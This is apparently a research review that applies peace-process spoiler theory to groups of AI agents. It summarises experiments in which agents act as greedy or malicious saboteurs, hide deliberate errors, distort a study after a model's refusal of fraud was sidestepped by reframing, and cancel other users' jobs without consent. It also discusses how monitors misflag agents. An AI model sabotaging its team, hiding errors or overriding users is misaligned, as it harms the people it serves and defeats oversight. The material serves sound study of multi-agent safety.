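Colombia's government signed a peace agreement in 2016 with the FARC, the rebel group that had stayed out of the 1991 deal. Prem, Rivera and colleagues (2019), in *Killing Social Leaders for Territorial Control*, found that killings of community leaders had already surged in former FARC strongholds after the group declared a permanent ceasefire in 2014. Armed groups outside the peace process were moving in and killing people who could organize local resistance. In the later published version, Prem and colleagues (2022) report that the surge was smaller where some aspects of the state were stronger and larger where there had been recent land disputes.

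The FARC's restraint left open territory that its rivals wanted, so these killings may have been attempts to take it rather than to wreck the agreement. An agreement can cause violence this way even if no outsider cares whether it survives.

FARC splinter groups added to the problem. Wyer found in *Peace Versus Profit* that they had become active again in roughly half the territory the FARC once controlled. Wyer attributes this mainly to local commanders, who could recruit quickly with cocaine profits. On this account, opportunity mattered more than extremism, which fits Greenhill and Major's criticism of Stedman better than Bueno de Mesquita's division between moderates and extremists.

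People who honor an agreement can become targets when their old organization splits. *Either with us or against us* (February 2026) documents selective violence against demobilized rebels after rebel groups fragment. A rebel deciding whether to disarm therefore has to consider the danger from former comrades as well as from the government.

Colombia's agreement failed to bring peace to much of the FARC's former territory, but it did not lead to a renewed war with the FARC as a whole. Nilsson's main analysis would probably count this as continued peace between signatories, because the analysis leaves out groups that form after an agreement. That would be a misleading description of life for villagers under a splinter group.

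### Which agreements get signed, and where custodians go

Researchers can study only agreements that were signed. If parties refuse to sign when they expect an outsider to destroy the deal, the signed deals will be those most likely to survive an outsider. Nilsson's theory implies this selection. The results are therefore better evidence that signatories can often judge when to go ahead without a group than that a custodian can safely exclude any group it likes.

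Selection also makes custodians hard to evaluate. Suppose peacekeepers halve the risk that an agreement fails, but go only to places where the risk would otherwise be 80%. If the risk is 40% everywhere else, agreements will fail equally often with and without peacekeepers, so peacekeepers will appear useless. Selection of this kind may explain why Nilsson found about twice the risk of renewed fighting where non-UN peacekeepers were present. Those peacekeepers may also have been ineffective, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

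The bias can run the other way. Walter, in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, found that between 1940 and 1990, negotiation ended 55% of wars between states but only 20% of civil wars. Talks to end civil wars always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the settlement, and usually failed when none did. But outside powers may offer guarantees mainly when they expect an agreement to hold, which would make guarantees look more effective than they are. A firm guarantee can also be hard to tell from a hollow one until somebody tests it, as the extremists did in Rwanda.

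Experiments with AI agents can avoid this problem. Researchers can add a spoiler or a custodian to some groups at random and compare them with groups that have none.

### Which of Stedman's claims have statistical support

Stedman called spoilers the greatest source of risk in making peace. Nilsson's results support only the weaker claim that groups outside an agreement are a major source of violence. Peace between the signatories was more than twice as likely to fail if the war had killed over 1,000 people in battle in any single year, a much clearer effect than any Nilsson found for excluding a group.

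The evidence partly supports the claim that custodians make the crucial difference. Walter's findings on guarantees are consistent with it, and Ogutcu-Fu found that agreements lasted longer when they provided for peacekeepers. But these studies measure only whether outsiders promised or provided help, not whether a custodian diagnosed a spoiler correctly or chose the right response, which Stedman thought explained the different outcomes in Cambodia and Rwanda.

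The evidence is stronger for two lessons about circumstances. Ogutcu-Fu's results support the view that agreements are safer when outside powers want the same thing, although the doubt about cause and effect remains. Ogutcu-Fu also found a higher risk of failure after conflicts over natural resources, though the result was not significant in every version of the analysis. The higher risk is consistent with the role of diamonds in Angola and cocaine in Colombia.

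Nilsson's results indirectly support the departing-train strategy, since signatories often kept the peace while an excluded group fought on. But Nilsson treated every armed party as a potential spoiler without sorting them by aims, so the results can't show that the strategy suits total spoilers in particular.

Stedman's advice to match the response to the type of spoiler still rests only on case studies. Findley and Young did not assign motives to the groups they studied. Reiter found that moderates as well as extremists use spoiling as a bargaining tool, which makes it harder to infer a spoiler's type from its conduct.

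## What happens when one AI agent in a group is greedy or malicious?

One greedy or malicious agent usually makes a group of AI agents do worse, and it tends to do the most damage when it makes the final decision or instructs the others. The size of the damage is uncertain because most experiments used few runs and models that are now old. Honest groups also fail often, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage a spoiler causes.

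### A negotiation with one greedy party

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts an exercise from negotiation classes in which six parties bargain over a project such as an airport. One party proposes the project, another funds it, and the rest include an environmental group and parties that would gain from it. They have to settle five issues with several options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

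Each party gives every deal a secret score of up to 100 and has a minimum score it will accept. A deal is valid if at least five of the six parties accept it and neither the proposer nor the funder vetoes it. About 55 of the 720 deals are valid, and only 12 satisfy all six parties.

The agents take 24 turns in all and see only the last six messages. The proposer then makes a final offer, which decides the result. In the cooperative version, Abdelnabi and colleagues told every agent to prefer any deal above its minimum to no deal. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested in 2023 and 2024, reached a valid deal in 81% of runs.

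A greedy agent gets the same payoff without a deal as a cooperative one. If its minimum is 50, a deal worth 51 is still better for it than no deal. But it is instructed to get the highest score it can, so it may hold out for 80. Stedman's greedy spoiler also adjusts its demands to how much it would lose by obstructing, but this experiment did not vary that loss.

Success fell to 57% when the greedy agent represented a party that wanted to restrict the project, such as the environmental group, and to 27% when the greedy agent was the proposer. The proposer has a veto and writes the final offer, so the other agents can't outvote it or correct a greedy offer. This is the clearest example in these experiments of a veto letting one agent block a deal by demanding too much.

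With about 20 runs of each version, chance could easily produce a gap of 20 points. Only the greedy proposer's effect, a drop of 54 points, is too large to dismiss as chance.

Counting valid deals also misses some of the harm, because a greedy agent can distort a deal without preventing it. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that the proposer's final offer sometimes favored the greedy agent at the expense of the other parties or the proposer itself.

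### How a saboteur makes the voting rule stricter

The saboteur is a total spoiler because its fallback payoff is more than 100 points, more than any deal could give it. Abdelnabi and colleagues told it to prevent an agreement if it could, and otherwise to raise its own score. Its general tactic was to isolate one party. The saboteur chose the target in one version, and the experimenters chose it in another.

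A valid deal normally needs the consent of the proposer, the funder and any three of the other four parties. If one of those four is a saboteur, the group can't count on its consent, so all five remaining parties must accept.

With a saboteur present, a deal works only if it suits all five of the other parties, which leaves fewer deals to find. Of the 55 valid deals, 12 suit everyone and 43 leave exactly one party below its minimum. If those 43 were spread evenly among the four parties without a veto, the saboteur would be the party below its minimum in about 11 of them. Together with the 12 that suit everyone, that would leave the group about 23 workable deals.

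GPT-4 agents still succeeded in 63% of runs when the saboteur chose its target and 58% when the experimenters chose it. The stricter rule alone might explain this drop. In separate runs without a saboteur, Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the parties' minimum scores so that fewer deals were valid. Success fell to 65% with 30 valid deals and to 30% with 17. The saboteur therefore did no more damage than expected from losing a vote, although the comparison is rough.

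The saboteur's arguments often failed because the other agents sided with the majority against it. It did better when it had an assigned target, and the target scored lower in the final deal. This worked especially well when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the proposer and the funder.

Less capable agents did about as much harm as spoilers. The success rate was 50% when the older GPT-3.5 was the proposer, and 62% when it represented the parties that stood to gain from the project, almost the same as with a saboteur. Changing the reasoning steps in the agents' instructions moved GPT-4's success rate between 15% and 81%, a wider range than any spoiler produced.

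### A repetition with different results

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with two models from 2024, running each version 20 times. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a valid deal.

| Version | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 55% | 85% |
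| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two greedy parties that gain from the project | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses its target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

Among the versions with a single spoiler, only the one with a greedy proposer lowered the success rate of both newer models, and GPT-4o mini succeeded in just two fewer runs out of 20. Adding a saboteur did not change Qwen's success rate, and GPT-4o mini reached more deals with a saboteur than without one.

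The spoilers did follow their instructions. Greedy agents kept higher scores for themselves, and an agent did worse when a saboteur was assigned to target it than when the saboteur had no assigned target. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that a single greedy party may have led the others to concede earlier or form broader coalitions, which would explain why deals became more common, but they did not test this explanation.

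GPT-4o mini was also a poor negotiator to begin with. It found a valid deal in 55% of runs, while a simple program that improved one issue at a time, in random order, found one in 63%. If a group often fails because its agents are confused, a change that happens to focus the discussion could help more than a spoiler hurts. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found errors in the original scoring code that could have inflated its success rates.

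These results support the original finding about a greedy proposer but not the one about a saboteur without a veto. The models tested are also well behind today's best. Two small DeepSeek reasoning models reached valid deals in 90% and 95% of cooperative runs, but Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did not report how these models fared against a spoiler. In *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark of ordinary bargaining, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 closed between 88% and 99% of their single-issue negotiations. Current models are probably better at reaching deals to begin with, but that does not show how well they would withstand sabotage, and the same improvement could make a saboteur more capable.

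### A greedy newcomer at a shared lake

A spoiler can also damage a resource that a group has been managing well. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse*, using GovSim, the resource-sharing simulation mentioned earlier.

In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The five can safely catch 10 tons each, because the 50 tons they leave will double to 100.

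Suppose four agents keep catching 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20. The group takes 60 tons in the first month, leaving 40, which double to 80. In the second month it takes another 60, leaving 20, which double to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons but there are only 40, so they empty the lake.

One agent that doubles its catch can therefore destroy this lake in three months, even if no other agent copies it. The forest described earlier survived a lone greedy agent, partly because that agent was one of ten instead of one of five. The forest also grew back faster once the agents had depleted it, whereas the fish can at most double. The harm a greedy agent can do depends on the resource as well as on how the others respond.

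Piatti and colleagues let four agents running on GPT-4o, their best model, manage the resource for three months. They then added a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit and ignore the welfare of others. The newcomer had no record of the earlier discussions or of what the group had settled on.

| Measure, averaged over the three settings | Without newcomer | With greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
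| Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | 53% | 33% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average units collected per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality of shares (100 is perfectly equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The survival rates correspond to 8 of 15 runs without the newcomer and 5 of 15 with it, a difference of only three runs. The drop in what the agents collected is more striking, at almost half. But the comparison groups had no newcomer, so some of the harm may have come from adding an agent that didn't know the group's rules, even if it had meant well.

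The experiment shows little sign that defection spread. If the original agents had copied the newcomer, the share of harvests above the sustainable level should have risen sharply. It rose only from 10.8% to 15.7%, and the newcomer alone could have caused that rise. In one run that Piatti and colleagues describe in detail, the original agents influenced the newcomer instead. It took a large harvest in its first month, then cut back after discussions with them.

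Later work has focused on remedies. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), which builds on GovSim, cites tests of elected leaders, reputation and sanctions.

### How many stubborn agents can overturn a convention

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, studied how a few agents can change what all the others do. They repeatedly paired agents at random from a group of 24. Each agent in a pair chose the letter Q or M. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five interactions and could not recognize a partner they had met before.

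Groups settled on one letter without any leader. Ashery and colleagues then started groups in which every agent already used the same letter and added commitment types, agents that always chose the other letter. They looked for the smallest number of these agents that could convert the whole group.

| Model | Group size | Needed to overturn the favored letter | Needed to overturn the other letter |
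|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The "favored" letter is the one that groups of that model usually settled on by themselves. For Llama-3.1, the other letter was so unstable that the group abandoned it even without stubborn agents. The 2% figure for Llama-3 means that one agent in a group of 48 changed what everyone else did. In an earlier experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

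These thresholds are approximate. Ashery and colleagues ran each test ten times for three of the models and only three times for Llama-3. For most models, the change also had to happen within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might have succeeded with more time. The agents' short memory probably helped the stubborn ones, because two or three meetings with them could make up half of what an agent remembered.

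Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing how defection spreads. An agent that meets a stubborn partner may switch letters, and its next partner may then switch too. But the agents had no temptation to cheat, since both letters earned the same reward and switching was a reasonable way to match more partners. The results therefore show that a small minority can start a cascade, but not how easily such a minority could end a pact in which each agent gains by cheating.

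Below the threshold, the damage was limited. With one stubborn agent in a group of 24, each of the others meets it about once in 23 rounds. If nobody else switches, their average score falls from 100 points a round to about 93. Before any spoiler appears, a custodian could let a group run without a fixed rule and see which rule it settles on, because a rule the agents would have adopted anyway may be much harder to overturn.

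### One faulty member of a team

When agents work on a shared product, a bad agent can spoil it without blocking any decision. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing team designs on writing code, solving math problems, translating and judging text quality. The researchers either rewrote one agent's instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages, without telling the other agents.

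| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All discuss the work as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | Some discuss the work, and another oversees them | 5.5% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's advantage to its top agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. In a linear team, a later agent may have only one version to work from.

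The three structures ranked in the same order for both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and for both ways of adding mistakes. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for hierarchical teams rather than 5.5%. Each structure also had only two designs, which differed in size and in the roles of their agents. One linear design and one flat design worked only on code, where a faulty agent did the most damage, and this may have exaggerated the hierarchy's advantage.

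Huang and colleagues never made the top agent in the hierarchical teams faulty. In a linear team and a flat team, corrupting agents that gave instructions hurt performance more than corrupting agents that carried out the work. The linear team's coding score was 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. A hierarchy may therefore protect a group from its ordinary members while leaving it more exposed to its leader, much as in the negotiation with a greedy proposer.

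The drop in performance also depended on the task. It was 22.6% in coding, 9.9% in math, and about 5% in both translation and judging text. A single wrong line can make a program useless, while a translation with one clumsy sentence is still mostly right.

Obvious mistakes sometimes improved the group's work. In one case, an agent spotted an inserted error and asked for a correction, and the revision also fixed an older error that everyone had missed. Subtle mistakes did more harm. When Huang and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions, performance fell by 11.4% with GPT-3.5 and 18.2% with GPT-4o. The drop was larger with GPT-4o because it was better at following the instruction to hide its errors. Better models may therefore make saboteurs more capable, as well as the agents that have to catch them.

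In one linear coding team, checks recovered most of the performance lost to a faulty agent. The team scored 76.2 without the faulty agent and 43.3 with it. Its score rose to 75.0 when the agents could challenge one another's work and an extra agent inspected every message. However, the inspector was honest, and the faulty agent had no chance to adapt to the inspector.

The faulty agent did this damage because the others trusted its work. None of the three mechanisms discussed earlier explains it, since the agent did not withhold consent, make the others suspicious or persuade them to cheat. Too much trust is the problem in a team with a hidden saboteur, even though losing trust can end an agreement.

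Random failures are easier to withstand than deliberate ones. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 networks of agents that discussed chess questions and combined their answers. In each round, every agent had some chance of giving a random answer. Networks with more agents and more links between agents generally withstood these errors better. Extra agents help when their mistakes are unrelated, but a saboteur can choose mistakes that the others are likely to miss.

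### When a warning does the damage

These experiments provide little evidence about the loss of trust that Kydd and Walter's model describes, because the honest agents did not know that a spoiler might be present and so had no particular reason to doubt one another. The closest evidence comes from Berdoz and colleagues' number game, where the larger model reached agreement less often when its instructions mentioned possible malicious agents, even though there were none.

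A warning can also do harm when nobody suspects bad intentions. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. The agents received a routing tip, and in some runs it came with a one-sentence warning that others might follow it. With the warning, most of the group avoided the road they expected to be busy and congested the other one instead. The average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched.

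The agents had the same information and reacted to it in the same way, without being hostile or even distrustful. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all get stuck on one road. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44.

Testing Kydd and Walter's model would require a different design. Experimenters could set up the earlier example of two companies sharing computing credits and vary only the information one company's agent receives about how tightly the other company controls its agents.

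### Groups that fail without a spoiler

To measure the harm a spoiler does, researchers need to know how the same group would have done without one. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides this baseline for much newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. It compares teams in which each user has a separate agent with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone. The users' requests compete for a shared resource, but no agent has instructions to obstruct.

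The tests covered 77 scenarios in four settings: researchers sharing an overnight computing budget, programmers sharing a queue for releasing software, patients seeking urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placing a joint food order or booking. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in the first three settings.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
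|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Software queue | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the joint orders and bookings, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Teams whose agents could not message one another did even worse in some settings, achieving only 7% of the best possible value with the computing budget. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Claude Opus 5 did better without direct messages.

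Larger teams often failed because many of their agents did nothing. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the percentage of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. An observer could easily mistake this inactivity for stalling.

Other conduct looked even more like spoiling. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' computing jobs without their consent about four to seven times per run. Claude Opus 5 never did this. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more valuable work in total than runs of the same scenario without it. An agent can therefore harm another user while improving the group's results, so neither the group's total nor a complaint from the harmed user is enough to identify a spoiler.

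In the joint orders, at least one agent overrode another user's request in 65% to 77% of team runs, depending on the model. Claude teams also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of their runs, according to another Claude model. Paliskara and colleagues did not check that model's judgments against human ones, and they did not establish that either behavior caused the poor results.

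Poor timing explains some of the failures better than bad faith. The user's request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of completed runs, but the agent read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Claude Opus 5, the agents honored the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when the same cases were rerun without the rule.

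The clinic's problem also had a simple remedy. Claude Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95% when it was told to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This was better than the coordinator's result, so separate agents with suitable rules need not do worse than a coordinator. A custodian looking for a saboteur to expel would have found none and left the problem in place.

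Groups can also fail without a spoiler when their agents are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups choosing between two options, one with room for six jobs and the other for two. In 24 runs where the agents saw a record of an earlier success, they all chose the larger option and finished six jobs of a possible eight. Greater ability does not necessarily solve such problems. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) finds that when devices compete for a limited resource, overload nearly disappears if the resource is abundant.

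A coordinator is not always an option. It sees every user's request, which rival companies may not want to share, and because it is in charge of everything, it could do great harm if it were itself greedy or malicious.

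## Who identifies the spoiler, and what if they are wrong?

The custodian usually has to identify the spoiler, but often can't do so from the breach alone, because fear, greed and error can all lead to the same breach. Automated monitors help, but when spoilers are rare, most of the agents they flag may be honest. Expelling every flagged agent could therefore do more harm than the spoilers would.

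### One breach, several explanations

A party may break an agreement out of fear, out of greed, or because it never meant to keep it. Stedman adds that the party's leader may want to comply but fear a revolt by hardliners, or may have lost control of some of the fighters. An attack by a group outside the talks is just as ambiguous, since the group may be trying either to destroy the talks or to force its way into them.

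When a software agent breaks an agreement, another common explanation is error. Suppose a pact limits each agent to 20 computing credits a day from a shared pool, and one agent uses 30.

| Explanation | How it could lead to overspending | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | The agent expects others to exceed their caps and drain the pool | It stops once it has a guaranteed share |
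| Greed | It wants more and expects no penalty | It cuts back when the penalty rises |
| Tactical signature | Its principal joined in order to exploit the pact | It complies until a breach would pay most |
| Loss of control | Another program on the same account is spending the credits | The account's logs show two sources of spending |
| Error | It reads the cap as 20 credits per job | It stops once someone corrects it |

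None of this evidence is conclusive. A greedy agent might also stop after a correction, because it now knows that someone is watching.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that apparent defection in experiments may not reflect any strategy, because language models do not always pursue their assigned goals competently. It also says that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. Good behavior in an entrance test is therefore limited evidence of how an agent will behave once admitted.

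### Five reasons custodians misread spoilers

Stedman argued that the custodians' own organizations made spoilers harder to diagnose, and he identified five causes. Each has a likely counterpart in a company that operates AI agents, though this is conjecture.

Prior commitments can make a custodian trust the wrong party. The French military, which had close ties to Rwanda's Presidential Guard, came to see the rebels as the side that wanted everything and ignored clear signs that Hutu extremists were planning genocide. An operator might be similarly slow to suspect an agent that runs on the operator's own model or belongs to its largest customer.

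An organization's doctrine can have the same effect. UN staff assumed that parties signed agreements in good faith and were reluctant to challenge violations for fear of seeming biased. A marketplace operator might likewise trust every agent with valid credentials, or refuse on principle to take sides between users.

Custodians also tend to focus on a single goal. The UN often reduced a complicated peace agreement to holding an election or, once war had resumed, to getting a ceasefire. An operator might similarly look only at how many tasks its agents finish. By that measure, an agent that delivers corrupted work on time looks better than one that delays the work to report the corruption.

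A custodian's organizational interests can discourage it from recognizing a spoiler, because doing so may oblige it to do something expensive or risky. Stedman thought this was one reason the UN ignored warnings in Rwanda. An operator that would have to suspend a profitable service if it acknowledged sabotage has a similar reason to call it a glitch.

The last cause of misjudgment is the custodian's role. Mediators tended to assume that a spoiler's demands were negotiable because their job was to negotiate. Similarly, engineers who write instructions for agents may assume that better instructions can fix any misconduct.

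Stedman identified these causes in hindsight, and the same habit can help or hurt. In Cambodia, the UN's focus on the election helped it withstand the Khmer Rouge but also led it to overlook the government's violence.

### A traitor in a research team

*How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, a blog post, describes a small experiment on whether agents can deal with a saboteur on their own. Six agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini produced a scientific report about random networks. One agent coordinated the work and randomly assigned the others to be the auditor, the analyst or one of three simulation leads.

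In six of the eleven runs, one agent had secret instructions to distort the study in five ways, such as removing outliers from only one side of the data and replacing "strong effect" with "modest variation". The other five runs had no saboteur.

| Saboteur's role | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The auditor objected to an undocumented change to the numbers, then approved it once the saboteur documented it | The team accepted the distorted analysis |
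| Simulation lead | The auditor found the problem in the code, but the saboteur refused repeated orders to fix it | In one run, the team left out the saboteur's data and submitted an incomplete study |
| Auditor | The other agents kept reversing its changes to their code, and it kept restoring them | The final data were corrupted |

The other agents noticed the changes in all three roles, but they had trouble judging and stopping them. The auditor mostly checked whether each step was documented and consistent, and less often whether it made scientific sense. The experimenter suspected that the auditor's instructions partly caused this.

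In another run, the coordinator wrote a program to undo the saboteur's changes, and the saboteur wrote one to "correct" everyone else's results. An observer who saw only two agents overwriting each other's work would have had to compare their changes with the study's original plan to tell which was the spoiler.

Looking for bad intentions might not have helped either. The model refused direct instructions to commit fraud, so the briefing presented the distortions as scientific standards and told the saboteur to be suspicious of its teammates. The saboteur wrote in its private diary that a request to keep the raw data conflicted with its mandate. A custodian who read the diary might have concluded that the saboteur was sincerely defending good practice.

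The experiment tested only one small model on one task. The post gives no results for the runs without a saboteur, so we don't know how often a team of honest agents would accuse one of its members.

### Faulty agents and hostile ones

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of agents. Reliable agents follow the rules and give good answers, faulty ones follow the rules but make mistakes, and adversarial ones may do anything. The paper assumes that the other agents can't tell a faulty agent from an adversarial one.

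Their method therefore judges answers instead of agents. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to a set number of those it rates below its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. An older method relied on each agent's stated confidence, which an adversary can fake.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods in groups of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that always claimed complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, in groups where every agent could talk to every other, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% with the older method and from 83% to 82% with the new one. On 100 math problems, the new method also raised the weak agents' accuracy from 26% to 34%, which could not have happened if the group had expelled them for their early mistakes.

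This approach works only if agents can recognize a good answer. It is less useful in a dispute over how to divide computing credits, where there may be no correct answer to check.

An agent may also misbehave because another agent has corrupted it. *INFA-Guard* (2026) describes a defense that labels suspicious agents as either attackers or "infected". Removing only an infected agent leaves the attacker free to corrupt others.

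### When checking is nobody's job

Sometimes a group misses a problem because no agent looks for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five of Anthropic's Claude models by comparing single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and none were hostile.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With three of the models, the share of cases caught was 35 to 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for those built by single agents. With the other two models, the difference was at most about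 5 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished program or notice that it was missing patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Differences in testing, discovery and repair accounted statistically for 84% of the gap, although this does not prove they caused it.

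The table shows how much each change improved safety over an ordinary team, averaged across the models. In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and safety meant avoiding misinformation.

| Change | Sepsis program | News program |
|---|---|---|
| Add a group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 4.3 points |
| Have the manager write a safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
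| Name a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Do both | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The specification set out what the whole system had to do to be safe. The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the finished product, with permission to change any file. Using both was the most reliable remedy, though it did not fully close the gap on the news task. On the sepsis task, neither telling every agent it was responsible for safety nor having agents review one another's work closed the gap.

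These teams had no spoiler, so the results don't show that a safety lead would catch one. The lead's authority would also be dangerous if a spoiler held it. The traitor in the research team succeeded as auditor by changing the other agents' code, so the custodian would need someone else to check the lead's changes.

### Why most flagged agents may be innocent

The custodians Stedman studied mostly failed to recognize spoilers. Automated monitors can make the opposite mistake, even when they seem accurate.

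Suppose 1 agent in 100 is a spoiler, and a monitor catches 90% of spoilers but wrongly flags 5% of the other agents. Among 10,000 agents, there are 100 spoilers, of which the monitor flags 90. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 others, or 495 agents. The share of flagged agents that are really spoilers is

90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15%.

More than five in six of the flagged agents are therefore innocent. The table shows how changing one part of the example affects this share.

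| Change to the example | Share of flagged agents that are spoilers |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| The monitor catches every spoiler | 17% |
| It wrongly flags 1% of other agents instead of 5% | 48% |
| A second, equally accurate monitor must also flag the agent | 77% |
| 1 agent in 10 is a spoiler | 67% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few spoilers. A second monitor helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, but two monitors running on the same model will probably share many mistakes. If both must agree, they would also catch only 81 of the 100 spoilers.

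A clean result is more informative. Only 10 of the 9,415 agents that the first monitor did not flag are spoilers, or about 1 in 940.

In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2025) measured how often monitors missed hostile messages and flagged harmless ones, using 500 of each. A monitor running on the small model Gemma 4 12B caught 419 of the hostile messages and wrongly flagged 57 of the harmless ones. Another, running on Qwen3 8B, caught 217 and wrongly flagged 11. If 1 message in 100 were hostile, about 7% of Gemma's flags would be correct, compared with 17% of Qwen's.

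The harmless messages were deliberately difficult, so false alarms might be rarer in ordinary use. But if each harmless message had an 11.4% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, an honest agent that sent 20 messages would have a 91% chance of at least one. A custodian should therefore not expel an agent for a single flagged message.

Gosmar and Dahl also tested a simple check for suspicious patterns across whole conversations. It detected 40 of 50 hostile conversations but also flagged 25 of 50 harmless ones, including every one where an agent had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. With this check, it would be hard to tell an agent that stalls by endlessly asking for clarification from one that is being careful.

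Real attacks may be much rarer than 1 in 100. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, had a language model rate 14,966 comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The model identified 18 attempts to slip instructions to other agents, or about 1 comment in 830. About a tenth of the 5,000 agents in the sample received low ratings, but mostly for low effort and self-promotion.

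### The cost of each mistake

If the custodian expels an agent whose objection is right, the group loses the agent's work and its warning. In the research team, expelling the auditor that objected to the altered numbers would have helped the saboteur. Other agents might also stop raising problems if they saw that objecting could get them expelled.

The opposite mistake is to reward an agent that nothing will satisfy. The group then gives up resources, and the spoiler gains time and means to do more damage, as UNITA did in Angola. Stedman also warned that leniency toward one party can encourage others to cheat. Harshness may make the spoiler's opponents more aggressive if they take it as a sign that the custodian is on their side.

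Let *p* be the probability that a flagged agent is a spoiler, *H* the harm a spoiler would do if it stayed, and *E* the harm from expelling an honest agent. Expelling a flagged agent is worthwhile on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*E*. In the example where 15% of flags are correct, *H* would have to be more than 5.5 times *E*.

A milder response is justified at a lower probability that the flagged agent is a spoiler, because it costs an honest agent less. Suppose a spoiler would waste 30 credits, and expelling an honest agent would cost the group 10. Expelling a flagged agent would save about 4.6 credits on average but cost 8.5. If the custodian instead paused the agent's spending during an investigation, and the pause cost an honest agent only 1 credit, the average cost would fall below 0.9 credits. The pause would save more than it cost as long as it prevented at least a fifth of the harm.

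### When agents report one another

A custodian can't watch everything, so it may ask agents to report misconduct. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, competing chatbots and a shared fishery. Half the agents in each group were bad. In one version, Ye and Steinhardt had trained the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations.

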